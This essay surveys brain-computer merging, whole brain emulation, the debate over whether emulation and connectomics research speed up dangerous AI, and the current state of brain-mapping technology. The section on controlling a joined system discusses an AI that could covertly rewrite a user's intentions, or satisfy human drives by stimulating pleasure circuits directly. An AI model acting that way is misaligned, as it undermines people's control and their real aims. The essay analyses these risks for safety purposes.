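A faster link gives people quicker help without making them think any better. It might even make them think a little worse. Musk concedes that squeezing an idea into a few words forces people to work out what matters in it. For a brain to think *with* a computer, the computer would have to take in neural signals and return something the brain could use. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, an online survey of ways to make people much cleverer, argues that programmers do not know how to write such software. Machine learning might produce it instead, and OpenAI has promised to help Merge Labs build AI models for its research.

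**Added memory.** People forget most of what they learn and can hold only a few things in mind at once. Musk expects implants to restore the ability to form memories in some patients, and eventually to let people save copies of their memories. Both uses would prevent loss, but neither would make people more intelligent. To do that, the added memory would have to work like the brain's own, so that a mathematician could keep every step of a long proof in mind, or a half-forgotten result could come to mind when it was relevant. Memory that the person had to search would only give faster access to stored information.

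**Stimulation.** A device uses electrical, magnetic or ultrasound signals to make the brain work better, for instance by sharpening attention, but the brain still does all the thinking. The *Overview* doubts that magnetic pulses or ultrasound would raise anyone's best performance. They might free people from inhibitions or unhelpful states of mind, but people sometimes reach good states without them. There is also an evolutionary reason for doubt, since a simple change to the brain that made people cleverer without drawbacks would probably have evolved already. The exceptions are changes whose drawbacks no longer matter. For example, a brain that burned more energy would have been a burden to a hungry ancestor, but is hardly one to somebody with plenty of food.

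**Direct links between brains** would use electrodes to read signals from one person's neurons and write them into another's, so that two people could share ideas without turning them into speech. The *Overview* suggests that they might also share thoughts neither could yet put into words, but says it is unclear whether this would make them much better at hard problems. It argues that one person with two brains would be far cleverer, but that connecting two people is not the same as giving one person a second brain.

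The same equipment could connect distant parts of a single brain. White matter, the brain's long-distance wiring, takes up about a tenth of a rodent's brain and about half of a human's, which suggests that communication between regions matters a lot for intelligence. The *Overview* guesses that a major effect would take over a million new connections, at least a hundred times more than current implants provide. Linking two people might take about a hundredth as many.

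**Gradual replacement of neurons.** Surgeons would replace neurons one by one with artificial equivalents, as in Chalmers's thought experiment. At first this would not raise intelligence, because the artificial neurons would do only what the originals did and would have to keep pace with the living cells around them. The gain would come once no living neurons remained and the whole system could run faster.

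Once every neuron has been replaced, the person is an emulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense. If each artificial part follows the same rule as the neuron it replaced and keeps the same connections, the whole brain's rule is unchanged. An engineer could record the state of each part, load the record into another computer and run a second copy. Gradual replacement therefore requires the same knowledge as scanning about which biological details matter, and enhancing the emulation would carry the same risk of changing its values. The advantage of gradual replacement over scanning is that the person stays alive and awake, and can ask the surgeons to stop if something feels wrong.

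The *Overview* considers a biological alternative, which is to grow more than 100 million neurons in a laboratory and transplant them into a living brain. This would not lead to an emulation, but nobody yet knows how to grow neurons of good enough quality, and the new cells might not connect usefully with the old ones.

### Who would control a joined system

Another moment in Bashkansky's picture of 2027 suggests how little the human part might do. While making coffee, the user thinks briefly about lunch with a job candidate the next day. The AI guesses that an updated chart would be useful for the conversation and starts work on it without being asked. The guess is harmless, but the AI has inferred the goal and chosen the means from a passing thought.

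With a much more capable AI, the person could still approve or reject plans, but the AI would have drawn them up and predicted their effects. If it does this honestly and in the person's interest, someone has already solved the alignment problem by other means, and the person could review the plans with a keyboard, only more slowly. Otherwise, the person's approval guarantees very little. The link might even make things worse. Critics point out that an AI connected to a brain could read the person's intentions and, if the device also writes signals, change them, possibly while the person still feels in charge.

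In Musk's three-layer model, the limbic system directs a cortex much cleverer than itself, so a simpler mind might also be able to direct a superintelligent one. But the cortex and the limbic system evolved together in one animal, and neither can survive without the other. An AI that a company trained separately has no such tie to its user.

The limbic system also has only loose control over the cortex. Musk notes that most sex has no reproductive purpose. The cortex gets the pleasure while avoiding the children that the drive evolved to produce. An AI that worked to keep human limbic systems happy could take a similar shortcut by stimulating the brain's pleasure circuits directly, which few people would regard as serving human aims. Musk suggested only that an AI might serve the limbic system in a "benign scenario". His suggestion describes how a trustworthy AI might behave but gives no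 reason to expect that AI will be trustworthy.

His point about slow communication is more convincing. Even an AI with good aims can fail people by misunderstanding them, and brain signals might give it information that people find hard to put into words. People can also trust an AI with some tasks and not others. They already give AI tasks whose results they can check, and a faster link might let them check more. However, better information about what someone wants does not make an AI act on it, and even with a faster link, people could not check work faster than they can think.

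Some supporters argue that the person and the machine would form a single mind, so there would be no second mind to disagree. If engineers added artificial parts slowly enough, the brain might learn to use them as its own, and the machine's thinking would then be the person's thinking. This is believable for a memory store or a small patch of replaced neurons, but much less so for a large model that is fully trained and far more capable than the brain before the two are joined.

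Brain stimulation and links between brains avoid the difficulty because no AI does the thinking, although linked people would have to settle whose wishes prevail. But with these methods people also gain nothing from progress in AI, and benefiting from that progress was the reason for merging. The more a joined system relies on AI for its intelligence, the more its safety depends on the AI.

The value of human control also depends on the character of the person who has it. The pessimists want people to become wiser as well as cleverer, but none of the five mechanisms obviously makes anyone wiser. A perfect implant would make a cruel person more capable without making them less cruel.

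### Whether the person survives

The philosopher Susan Schneider raises a different objection in *Artificial You* (2019). Someone who merges with AI to become superintelligent might die in the process and leave a superintelligent successor behind. Whether that happens depends on what makes a person the same person over time. If a person is a living brain, replacing the brain kills them. If a person has a soul, nobody can say whether it would stay with the new parts.

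Many supporters of merging believe instead that a person is a pattern of information. Kurzweil compares people to the pattern water makes as it flows past rocks, which lasts even though the water keeps changing. Schneider thinks this view gives supporters less assurance that they would survive merging than they suppose. Radical enhancement is meant to change how someone thinks, so it alters the pattern, and nobody has a principled way to say how much alteration a person survives. Two copies could also share one pattern, as BioDave and DigiDave do, so having your pattern cannot be enough to make somebody you. Schneider advises humility about these questions and caution about irreversible changes.

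Musk holds the pattern view in its simplest form. He told Fridman that death is fundamentally the loss of information. In his view, it would not matter if a machine painlessly took someone apart and rebuilt them a moment later with nothing missing. He may be right about teleporters, but his argument doesn't answer Schneider, who questions the pattern view itself. It also applies only to a process that preserves everything, whereas the purpose of merging is to change people.

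A better reply is that a child of five becomes an adult with different abilities, beliefs and tastes, and almost everyone thinks the child survived. Chalmers makes a similar argument about gradual uploading. If surgeons replaced 1 per cent of a brain each month with parts that worked identically, the patient would seem to survive every operation, and it would be odd to say that they had died along the way. The argument is weaker for enhancement, because each operation changes the patient a little, and many small changes might add up to a different person even if no single operation was fatal.

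The seriousness of the danger depends on the mechanism. Someone who takes off a headband still has their own brain, so Schneider's objection hardly applies to them. It applies fully to people who replace their neurons, or who add so much artificial thinking that the original brain becomes a minor part.

Some people would still accept the risk. For someone who would die anyway, a successor with their memories and personality may be the next best thing to survival. The safety argument for merging also holds if the result is a successor, provided that it keeps human aims. Schneider's objection counts more against the promise that people alive today will not be left behind, because anyone who dies in the merge is left behind.

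### How the route compares with emulation

Most integration would be far gentler than the destructive scanning that emulation now requires, though some of it still involves serious surgery. Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, became Neuralink's first patient in January 2024. Vance's *The Merge* describes how a surgeon cut out a circle of Arbaugh's skull so that a robot could sew electrode threads into his brain. Musk thinks healthy people should wait until thousands of patients have used implants for years with minimal risk. According to UNIAN's *ChatGPT's Creator Takes Up Technology for Joining the Human Brain with AI*, Altman would like to think a question and have ChatGPT answer it, but he has said that he would not have anything implanted in his head.

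Merge Labs and Subsense are trying to connect brains to machines without putting implants in brain tissue. Merge Labs plans to detect the activity of neurons with ultrasound, using proteins to strengthen the signal. The device might at first sit on the membrane around the brain, and the proteins would probably require gene therapy. Subsense wants people to inhale magnetically controlled particles through the nose and wear a cap that operates them. It is still experimenting on mice, and International Business Times Australia's *AI Pioneer Ray Kurzweil Joins Startup Building Brain Interface* reports that it hopes to start human trials as soon as 2027.

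A headband is easy to take off, and a surgeon can switch off an implant, although its electrodes may leave scars. Gene therapy would be harder to undo, and nobody could put back neurons that surgeons had replaced. Even a removable device might become hard to give up once its owner relied on it for memory or work. With emulation, the volunteer can never return to their old body, but the operators can restore a saved copy if a change goes badly, which is impossible with a living brain.

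Emulation could increase intelligence further than joining a brain to a machine. A joined brain still has to fit inside a skull and think at the speed of neurons. The attached machine doesn't have these limits, but if it grows enough, it does most of the thinking, which again raises the question of how to control it. An emulation can run faster or grow larger as hardware allows. The *Overview* describes this freedom as a danger too, and says an emulation's values are more likely to drift than those of someone who starts with a normal human brain and modifies it.

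Integration could reach more people than emulation, which matters if the aim is to leave nobody behind. A few scanned volunteers could supply a whole workforce of emulations while everyone else stayed as they were. Musk expects hundreds of millions of people to have Neuralinks within a couple of decades, and Merge Labs says it wants a product that as many people as possible can use. But the early versions may be expensive. Core Memory puts the cost of making enough gene therapy for one adult at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Olson reports that Alexandr Wang, the billionaire who leads Meta's superintelligence programme, wants to delay having children until implants can augment their intelligence. If billionaires' children get implants first, they could leave the rest of humanity behind before machines do.

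## The case that emulation research would speed up dangerous AI

Emulation and neural integration both require scientists to learn far more about how brains work, and scientists cannot choose who uses what they learn. Critics of emulation fear that, long before anyone could copy a mind, AI companies would learn from the research how to reproduce what makes people intelligent without whatever makes them care about each other.

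### Bostrom's warning

The argument goes back to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and Eth sets out its logic. Bostrom thought neuromorphic AI more dangerous than either de novo AI or emulation. Engineers who design an AI from scratch can try to give it an orderly structure, which makes it easier to align with the values they choose. Anything modelled on the brain is less orderly. An emulation may be the least orderly of the three, but it comes with the original person's values, which neuromorphic AI lacks.

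Better neuroscience and faster computers bring emulation closer, but they also help people build neuromorphic AI, which needs less biological detail. A project that pursues emulation as the safest kind of AI may therefore help someone else build the most dangerous kind. Bostrom concluded that it might be better to promote de novo AI even if emulation were safer.

### Why partial success could do harm

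In 2026, *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay apparently by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, expanded this warning into a general argument against the research. Benson-Tilsen, who disclaims any expertise in neuroscience, thinks a finished emulation would probably be worth its risks, but that solving anywhere between 5 and 95 per cent of the problems on the way to one would be "quite bad". Because finishing is so difficult, Benson-Tilsen expects most projects that make serious progress to stop within that range.

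The percentages are guesses, but there are good reasons to expect a long period of partial success. An emulation needs many ingredients, and researchers will not master them all at once. Some brain areas are hard to reach, some cell types are rare, and brain processes can take anywhere from milliseconds to days. Researchers also normally get expensive, noisy results first and better ones later. Benson-Tilsen imagines an exception, an instrument that yields no brain data for the first 95 per cent of its development and then all the data at once, which could let a project skip the partial stages.

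A partial emulation can be dangerous even if it can't talk or think. For example, an AI developer could take a very accurate long-term model of a single neuron, make millions of copies, connect them and train the result. AI companies are better placed than neuroscientists to exploit such a discovery, since they already employ people to turn ideas about intelligence into working products.

Making something useful is also easier than making something human. A mind that lacks one important part of human psychology might still be very capable. Emulation researchers start with none of these parts, so they are likely to build a powerful system well before they build one with human values.

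One commenter on the essay thought the danger irrelevant because AI companies are improving their systems quickly without help from brain research. The commenter argued that emulation is the safest thing to fund if governments ban AI research, and that if they don't, the companies will build superintelligence anyway. Benson-Tilsen replied that a ban would not last if research called emulation kept producing new AI algorithms. Benson-Tilsen also argued that the plan to rescue humanity with an emulation assumes it can do something the companies' AI cannot, so the researchers would have to work out how to put that ability into a computer before the project finished, and others could then take it.

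The second answer is more convincing against people who want an emulation to outthink AI than against those who only want workers they can trust. A trustworthy emulation could be valuable even if it had no ability that AI lacked, and in that case the research would have given AI developers little they needed.

### Ways to avoid the partial stages

Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesize that people can copy a brain without understanding it. If so, emulation research might avoid speeding up dangerous AI, because a team that never learned how the brain works would have no theory to leak. With a scanner that recorded every atom, the team could simulate the atoms on a computer and keep quiet if the attempt failed. Benson-Tilsen accepts the logic but doubts that a real project could work this way. People who think emulation is achievable usually rely on shortcuts, such as simpler models of neurons or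 small test emulations, and each shortcut is a partial emulation. The tools are also dangerous, because a team that can copy a whole brain can also copy a piece of cortex.

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, rejects the idea of copying a brain without understanding it, because the copy would run far too slowly. He points out that if engineers simulated a chip transistor by transistor, the fastest computer available could not run the 1972 game Pong in real time. They would have to work out the game's logic and run that instead. Byrnes and Benson-Tilsen therefore expect researchers to understand the brain before they can emulate it.

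Another participant doubted that brain scans would teach anyone much about intelligence. Researchers can already record every signal inside a language model, and this has not given them a theory of how it thinks. The point about theory is fair, but spillover into AI may not depend on it. AI developers routinely train systems they do not understand, and they could do the same with a copied piece of brain.

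A project could also leave out learning, which both Byrnes and Benson-Tilsen regard as the dangerous part. It would model only fast electrical activity, as in Dalrymple's plan, so the copy would behave like the person only briefly. Benson-Tilsen compares the usefulness of such a "one-minute-human" to that of a modern language model. Because language models already exist, a project made safer in this way would lose most of its purpose.

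Others would start with flies and mice, and move on to primates only when the methods worked. One supporter was confident that an emulated mouse would never become a runaway superintelligence. Benson-Tilsen worried instead that while the emulation team moved on to larger animals, someone else could take the mouse's cortex, multiply it many times over and train it. The supporter replied that a superintelligence derived from a chimpanzee would probably be friendlier than one derived from a language model. That might be true of a faithful copy, but an AI company would have no reason to keep it faithful.

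### When machine learning fills the gaps

Zanichelli and colleagues hope to use models trained on small animals to infer how human neurons behave. Benson-Tilsen warns that it is easier to find an algorithm that works than to find the one that people use. Each time a team fills a gap by training for good performance, the emulation becomes more capable but not much more human. It might match the person for thirty seconds, then become less and less human as its artificial learning rules take effect.

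The size of this problem depends on what the team trains the model to do. A model that has to match a real neuron's responses under many conditions has much less freedom to be inhuman than one that only has to help the whole system perform a task. In 2024, researchers used the looser method for two prominent models of the fruit fly's brain, fitting one to the fly's behaviour and the other to success at a task. Both may be good science, but there would be much less reason to expect a human emulation built that way to inherit human values.

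### Secret or open research

If the partial stages are unavoidable, one large, well-funded organisation might try to hide them by doing all the work in secret and publishing nothing until it had a complete emulation. Benson-Tilsen thinks this is implausible for a project that would take many years. Staff leave and take their knowledge with them, and learning that something is possible can prompt outsiders to look for it. Even the Manhattan Project, despite wartime secrecy, had Soviet spies among its scientists.

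Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) tentatively recommended the opposite policy, favouring open scientific methods and free software. They were asking how dangerous emulation itself would be, and thought much depended on computer security. Open technology seems safer if people can keep the computers that run emulations secure, but it may add to the danger if computers are deeply and unavoidably insecure. They leaned towards thinking that people could keep them secure.

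Their advice conflicts with the spillover argument. Open publication would let outsiders check an emulation project's work and would make it harder for one group to control the technology, but it would also give every AI company the partial results as soon as they existed. Good computer security would not prevent this, because companies would not need to steal published results. A project could publish its safety tests and keep its models of learning private, but the tests would be less convincing if outsiders could not see what was being tested.

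### Byrnes's case for mapping brains anyway

Byrnes agrees that a project aimed at complete human emulation would probably produce dangerous capabilities first. But he argued in 2023 that connectomics, the mapping of neurons and their connections, would do more good than harm. His case does not depend on emulation arriving before other AI.

Byrnes's argument rests on a theory about how the brain divides its work. Some regions, including the cortex and the cerebellum, run general learning algorithms. Others, mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, contain the circuits for innate drives such as hunger and the need for company. Byrnes wants researchers to understand the drives first. If they understand the learning algorithms first, people will be able to build powerful brain-like AI but won't know how to make it compassionate, even if they want to.

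Byrnes thinks neuroscience is doing these jobs in the wrong order. Nearly all the researchers with a talent for algorithms study the learning regions. They ask how a reward changes what the brain has learned, and pay little attention to how the brain decides what counts as a reward. The cortex is also easier to understand because its structure is fairly uniform, whereas the hypothalamus and brainstem contain a few thousand small groups of neurons, each with its own job. Byrnes estimates that scientists work out about ten of these groups a year, so the rest would take centuries at that pace.

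Connectomics could speed up this work without helping much with the cortex. A map of the cortex would mostly record what a brain has learned and reveal little about how it learned, much like having an AI model's finished parameters without the algorithm that trained them. Scientists have also studied small pieces of cortex for decades, so a map of the whole brain would add few new facts about the cortex's basic circuits. A wiring map would help more with the drives, because each of their circuits has to be worked out separately and the map would show researchers which ones to study first.

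Byrnes admitted that a map would not show which cells produce compassion, so researchers would still need theories and follow-up experiments. He expected the project to take a long time, with a basic human connectome in perhaps 2040 or 2050, and thought that was a reason to begin soon.

Benson-Tilsen accepts that connectomics alone would not produce an emulation, and is unsure whether it would help AI developers. But a map of the whole brain includes the cortex, and publishing it would make partial emulations easier to build. Some connectomics groups advertise this use. In *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, Payne (2024) lists making AI more human-like among the non-profit E11 Bio's reasons for wanting to map whole brains.

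Their deeper disagreement is about whether anyone can identify the safe projects in advance. Both men think the results have been bad when people promised a lot of safety in return for slightly faster AI, as they often have. Benson-Tilsen compares the choice to a used-car lot that probably has a good deal somewhere, but where the buyer can't tell which car it is. Byrnes thinks this standard goes too far, because almost any useful alignment work carries some risk of helping AI developers. He mentioned a paper on logical induction that Benson-Tilsen co-wrote. Benson-Tilsen agreed that it failed the standard and, in hindsight, probably should not have been published.

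Byrnes has the stronger argument, because a rule that forbids nearly all alignment research would do little to help people who need alignment solved. But his reasoning supports a narrower project than mapping the whole brain. Mapping the hypothalamus and brainstem first would bring most of the benefit he describes without mapping the cortex. The benefit also depends on AI developers wanting human-like drives in their systems and being able to add them. Another participant in the discussion doubted that connectomics would help much with either capability or alignment, because AI that is not closely modeled on the brain is advancing so fast.

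*Digital people could make AI safer* suggests that neuroscience done for emulation could also lead to fast brain-computer interfaces, which might help with alignment long before anyone copied a person. It expresses doubt that the same research would make AI more human-like.

### Eth's case for emulation first

Bostrom had a second reason to prefer de novo AI. The brain's design limits how far an emulation can improve, so de novo AI will eventually be more powerful, and its arrival will be dangerous whenever it comes. If emulation comes first, humanity has to survive two dangerous transitions, rather than the one it would face if de novo AI came first and went well.

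Eth disagrees, arguing that the first transition would be fairly mild and would make the second safer. The first emulations would be about as intelligent as people, and billions of people have lived without any one of them taking over the world. The brain's messy design would slow down attempts to improve it. Psychologists and psychiatrists could screen emulations for antisocial tendencies. Fast copies of clever and ethical people could then work on making de novo AI safe.

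Eth plots expected safety against similarity to the human brain as a J-shaped curve. Safety falls from de novo AI to neuromorphic AI as the designs get messier. It then rises steeply as the designs become close enough to a real brain to include its values, and full emulation is safer than de novo AI. The curve reflects both Eth's hope for emulation and Bostrom's warning, since moving from de novo AI to full emulation means passing through the less safe neuromorphic designs. Eth accepts this and supports faster emulation research only if it does not raise the chance that neuromorphic AI comes first.

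Eth thinks nanoscale neural probes could meet that condition. These devices, which do not yet exist, would sit inside a living brain and record many chemical signals from every neuron in a large circuit at once. According to Eth, emulation needs that much detail because so much of the brain's processing happens inside its cells. Neuromorphic AI needs only general principles, and its designers can invent substitutes for whatever they don't understand, so probes should help emulation more than neuromorphic AI.

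They would also help neuromorphic AI catch up with de novo AI, which looks like a serious drawback. Eth answers that a small boost would seldom change which of those two arrives first, because de novo AI draws on different research and will probably arrive much earlier or much later than either neuromorphic AI or emulation. Emulation and neuromorphic AI draw on similar research and might arrive at nearly the same time, so the same boost could change which of them arrives first.

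The argument was clever in 2017, but de novo AI has since progressed so rapidly that the race between the other two matters less. Byrnes's reasoning also counts against the probes. He considers a wiring map fairly safe because it is a snapshot that does not show how the brain learns. Probes would record a living brain while it learned, which is what someone looking for its learning algorithm would want.

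Gradually replacing a brain carries the same spillover risk as scanning one. In an online exchange about Eth's paper, a reader suggested to him that an artificial cortex could gradually replace a person's biological cortex as it failed. Eth replied that if its builders misunderstood how the brain processes information, the result might be intelligent without behaving like the original person, and would be closer to neuromorphic AI than to an upload.

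### How much neuroscience has helped AI so far

The historical record gives little support to the fear of spillover. A 2026 estimate, made with help from the AI model Claude, sorts twenty major ideas in deep learning by how much they drew on brain research. Two drew on it strongly: the original idea of a neural network, dated to 1958, and convolutional networks, a 1989 design for processing images. Five drew on it weakly. The other thirteen, including the transformer, the design behind today's language models, took nothing significant from it.

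Even the famous examples of neuroscience advancing AI are doubtful. Temporal-difference learning is a method in which a program improves its predictions of future reward by comparing each one with the next. Richard Sutton published it in 1988, drawing on psychology and mathematics. Neuroscientists found in 1997 that dopamine neurons seem to do something similar, so the AI method came first. Samuel Gershman, who studies both brains and AI, argued in 2024 that ideas have mostly travelled from AI to neuroscience. Convolutional networks, another famous example, relied from the start on many connections having exactly the same strength, which is implausible in a real brain.

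The same estimate uses this record to calculate how much $100 million of emulation funding would speed up AI:

- The world spends between $1 billion and $2 billion a year on basic neuroscience that might be relevant to AI, so $100 million is about 7 per cent of a year's spending.
- Neuroscience is responsible for perhaps 3 per cent of current progress in AI.
- Multiplying the two gives 0.21 per cent of a year, or about 0.8 days.

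The estimate ranges from 0.2 to 4 days, depending on how generous the assumptions are. It also covers the possibility of a sudden breakthrough. If there were a 20 per cent chance each decade of a neuroscience discovery that brought AI forward by five years, the average gain would be one year per decade. Neuroscience's share of progress would then be 10 per cent instead of 3, and the $100 million would bring AI forward by about two and a half days.

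These figures are reassuring about a modest grant, but an average can hide a small chance of a large effect. The calculation also treats emulation research as ordinary neuroscience, whereas Benson-Tilsen objects that it deliberately aims at whatever makes brains intelligent. He explains the poor record by arguing that neuroscience has not yet advanced far enough to offer much worth using, so the record neither refutes nor supports him. Anyone who thinks $100 million is too little to affect AI should also doubt that it would bring emulation much closer.

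### Flourish as a test

Flourish, a start-up founded in 2025, is now spending far more than that to find out whether brain data can improve AI. It raised $500 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026), a summary of a WIRED report. Bezos, the founder of Amazon, supplied about a fifth of the money. One of Flourish's neuroscientists has described the aim as collecting data at several scales to discover the brain's "core algorithm".

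Bloomberg's *Startup Bringing Brains to AI Aims for $2.5 Billion Valuation* (2026) reports that Flourish's commercial goal is energy-efficient AI. Flourish says a server-grade graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as a human brain to process information, and it hopes to cut the power AI needs by more than a factor of ten. SiliconANGLE reports that the company is setting up a neuroscience laboratory with electron microscopes, partly to study cortical columns, small structures that neuroscientists believe are important for processing information. Flourish expects a breakthrough within five years. Before then, it plans to release a model for consumer devices that can "learn continuously".

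Flourish is the kind of company that the spillover argument predicts. It has no plans to emulate anybody, but it has the money and the motive to use any discovery about how the cortex learns. Another such organisation is the Astera Institute, a non-profit that has promised more than $600 million over a decade to a programme, led by the neuroscientist Doris Tsao, on how brains produce intelligence and consciousness (Astera, 2025). McCaleb (2026), in *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, put Astera's support for brain-inspired AI at over $1 billion for the coming decade and said the work should make AI safer as well as more efficient.

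All this money shows that investors and donors believe brain data will help AI. A controlled comparison would be needed to show that they are right. Flourish could train two models with the same data and computing power, and give only one of them a component copied from the cortex. If that model did clearly better, and lost its advantage when engineers swapped the component for a conventional one, the improvement could be attributed to the design taken from the brain. The evidence would be stronger still if rival companies with no interest in neuroscience adopted the component.

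The experiment should also distinguish the effect of new data from that of existing knowledge. If Flourish succeeds using facts about cortical columns that were already in textbooks, its microscopes will have contributed little, and Byrnes will seem right that more maps of the cortex add hardly any danger. If its models keep improving as the microscopes produce more data, Benson-Tilsen's fear will look much more realistic. Lower energy use would not settle the question, since engineers can save energy in many ways that don't draw on knowledge of the brain.

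The case against emulation would weaken once AI developers had the brain's learning algorithm, because they could learn little more that was dangerous from an emulation project. Benson-Tilsen concedes that it might then be worth racing to map a human brain and finish an emulation before anyone turned the algorithm into a superintelligence.

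## Mapping a human brain

Scientists are far from mapping a human brain. The largest complete wiring map so far is of a fruit fly's brain, and nobody has finished one for a mouse. Scientists can trace neurons through a cubic millimetre of brain, about the size of a large grain of sand, but a human brain has about 1.2 million times that volume.

### How a connectome is made

Mapping starts when the animal dies and technicians pump preservatives through its blood vessels to fix every structure in place. They then take out the brain. For electron microscopy, they soak the tissue in a heavy metal such as osmium to make the cell membranes visible. A diamond knife cuts the tissue into slices between 30 and 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre) thick, and a microscope photographs each slice. Some laboratories instead shave the surface of a block of tissue with a beam of ions and photograph each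 newly exposed face.

Software then aligns the images, which is difficult because thin slices warp, fold and tear. Next, AI programs trace each neuron from image to image. Google's flood-filling networks, for example, start from a single pixel and spread outwards to the other pixels in the same cell. Other programs find the synapses. In the last stage, proofreading, people check the traced neurons and correct the mistakes.

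The images must be sharp enough to show the thinnest axons, the output fibres of neurons, which are about 50 nanometres wide, and the gap between two neurons at a synapse, which is 20 to 30 nanometres. Zanichelli and colleagues report that researchers usually want voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels, of 10 to 20 nanometres. At 20 nanometres, an axon one millimetre long passes through 50,000 images. If the software loses the axon in one of them, everything beyond that point is disconnected from the neuron in the map. Proofreaders call this a split error. In a merge error, the software joins two different neurons into one.

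### Electron microscopes and swollen tissue

Light microscopes are cheaper than electron microscopes and can show different molecules in different colours, but they blur anything smaller than about 250 nanometres. Expansion microscopy overcomes this limit by making the tissue bigger. Technicians soak a thin section in chemicals that set into a gel, then loosen the bonds that hold the tissue together. When they add water, the gel swells and moves the proteins farther apart. Repeating the process can enlarge the tissue 16 to 24 times in each direction. Fluorescent dyes then show the outlines of all the cells, and antibodies mark particular proteins.

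In 2025 a team demonstrated LICONN, an expansion method sharp enough to trace all the neurons in a small piece of mouse cortex. The table compares it with the fastest electron microscopes, which split their beam into up to 91 smaller ones. Most of the figures come from Zanichelli and colleagues.

| | Multi-beam electron microscope | Expansion microscopy (LICONN) |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | About 4 nm within a slice, 30 nm or more between slices | About 20 nm across, 50 nm in depth |
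| Speed | 100–200 million voxels a second | 17 million voxels a second |
| Brain tissue per microscope per year | Up to about 6 mm³, with 10 nm voxels | About 1.3 mm³ |
| Price of a microscope | $0.5 million to $10 million | A few hundred thousand dollars |
| Molecular detail | Very little | Types of synapse and some gap junctions; other expansion methods show about 20 proteins in one sample |

The electron microscope images tissue about five times as fast, but it can cost more than ten times as much. LICONN also reached its speed with an ordinary light microscope, and faster ones exist. The molecular detail LICONN captures could matter a great deal for emulation. An electron microscope shows a synapse but reveals little about its receptors, which help determine what an arriving signal does.

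Electron microscopy has produced every whole-brain connectome so far, while the LICONN sample measured about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. Collins, Huffman and Koene (2024), in *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics*, warn that gels can distort over long distances and that handling can damage them. A human brain expanded 24 times could be over 3.5 metres long, so technicians would have to cut it up and match the pieces afterwards.

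### The maps so far

| Brain or sample | Year | Neurons | State of the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 1986 | 302 | Complete |
| Fruit fly, female brain | 2024 | About 140,000 | Complete |
| Fruit fly, male brain and nerve cord | 2026 | About 166,000 | Complete |
| Zebrafish larva, whole brain | In progress | About 100,000 | Imaging and tracing done, proofreading under way |
| Mouse visual cortex, 1 mm³ | 2025 | About 120,000 | About 2 per cent proofread |
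| Human temporal cortex, 1 mm³ | 2024 | About 16,000 | 104 neurons proofread |

Mapping the worm's 302 neurons took over ten years, according to Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains*, because computers of the time could not process the images and the researchers traced every branch by hand. Software did the first tracing for the female fly, but UKRI's *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain* reports that proofreading still took 33 person-years, shared among 287 researchers and volunteers from the public.

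Google and the Janelia Research Campus released the male fly's map in September 2026. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes it as the largest brain map to date by number of neurons. According to the preprint *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome of the Drosophila male central nervous system* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025), the map took 13 months of imaging on seven electron microscopes and an estimated 44 person-years of proofreading.

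Even a complete map has gaps and errors. In the male fly, only 40.1 per cent of the detected connections have a proofread neuron at both ends. Most of the others involve fragments that nobody has attached to a cell. This fits the totals, since the software detected 312 million receiving sites and Google announced 125 million connections. The software also missed nearly a fifth of the real synapses, and nearly a fifth of those it reported were false. These errors may matter little to a biologist studying circuits in which neurons share many synapses, but nobody knows whether an emulation of a particular person could work despite them.

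Zebrafish larvae are transparent, so researchers can record a larva's brain activity before they slice the brain. Januszewski and Jain describe a preliminary dataset that combines activity and wiring from the same fish. A full, proofread zebrafish map has yet to appear.

Researchers have mapped only fragments of mammalian brains. BioTechniques' *What is connectomics?* reports that the mouse sample was cut into more than 25,000 slices and contains 523 million synapses. People and software had made 1,046,656 corrections to the map by September 2024, according to *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, but by early 2025 they had cleaned up only about 1,700 axons. The human sample came from an operation for epilepsy and is less than a millionth of a brain. Experts spent over 3.5 hours on each neuron they proofread.

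The cost per neuron has nevertheless fallen. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate it at about $16,500 in 2025 money for the original worm map and roughly $100 for recent zebrafish projects. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of the same research, extends the trend to about $1 by 2030.

The neurons in that trend differ greatly in how much tissue has to be mapped for each one. Dividing brain volume by number of neurons gives about 125 cubic micrometres of tissue for each fly neuron, 7,000 for each mouse neuron and 14,000 for each human one. To map a mouse brain at the same cost per neuron as a fly brain, a project would have to image and check over 50 times as much tissue per dollar. At $100 a neuron, a mouse connectome would cost $7 billion and a human one $8.6 trillion. At $1 a neuron, the human connectome would still cost $86 billion.

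### How software could take over the proofreading

E11 Bio (2024) attributes more than 95 per cent of the cost of a large connectome to proofreading. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that proofreading a difficult mouse neuron takes about 40 hours, which covers only the nearby part of its axon. At an outsourced rate of $10 an hour, this would cost $400.

One approach is to train software on the corrections people have already made. *Autoproof* (2025) describes a system that examined a million loose fragments from the male fly and made 200,000 joins reliable enough for the final map. This raised the share of complete connections by 1.3 percentage points and saved about four person-years, which is useful but small compared with the 44 that the map needed.

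Google's PATHFINDER, also from 2025, could bring a much larger improvement. Earlier programs mostly used a small area around the join to decide whether neighbouring fragments belonged together. PATHFINDER assembles the fragments in many possible ways, and a second AI model then uses a larger area to assess whether each result has a plausible shape for a neuron. In electron-microscope images of mouse cortex, it made about a tenth as many errors in tracing axons as the best earlier methods. Its developers calculate that this could let proofreaders work up to 84 times faster than previous estimates for a whole mouse brain. The test images were of high quality, however, and missing slices would make tracing harder.

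Protein barcodes allow software to trace neurons using more than their shape. E11 Bio's method, PRISM, uses harmless viruses to carry genes for 18 different marker proteins into the neurons of a living mouse. Each neuron takes up a random selection of the genes and fills with the corresponding proteins, whose combination serves as its barcode. After the mouse dies, technicians expand the brain tissue fivefold and stain it repeatedly to reveal the barcodes. If a slice is missing or an axon becomes too faint to follow, the software can search for the same barcode on the other side of the gap. In a piece of mouse hippocampus, this made automatic tracing eight times more accurate than a single colour did, and it matched fragments hundreds of micrometres apart.

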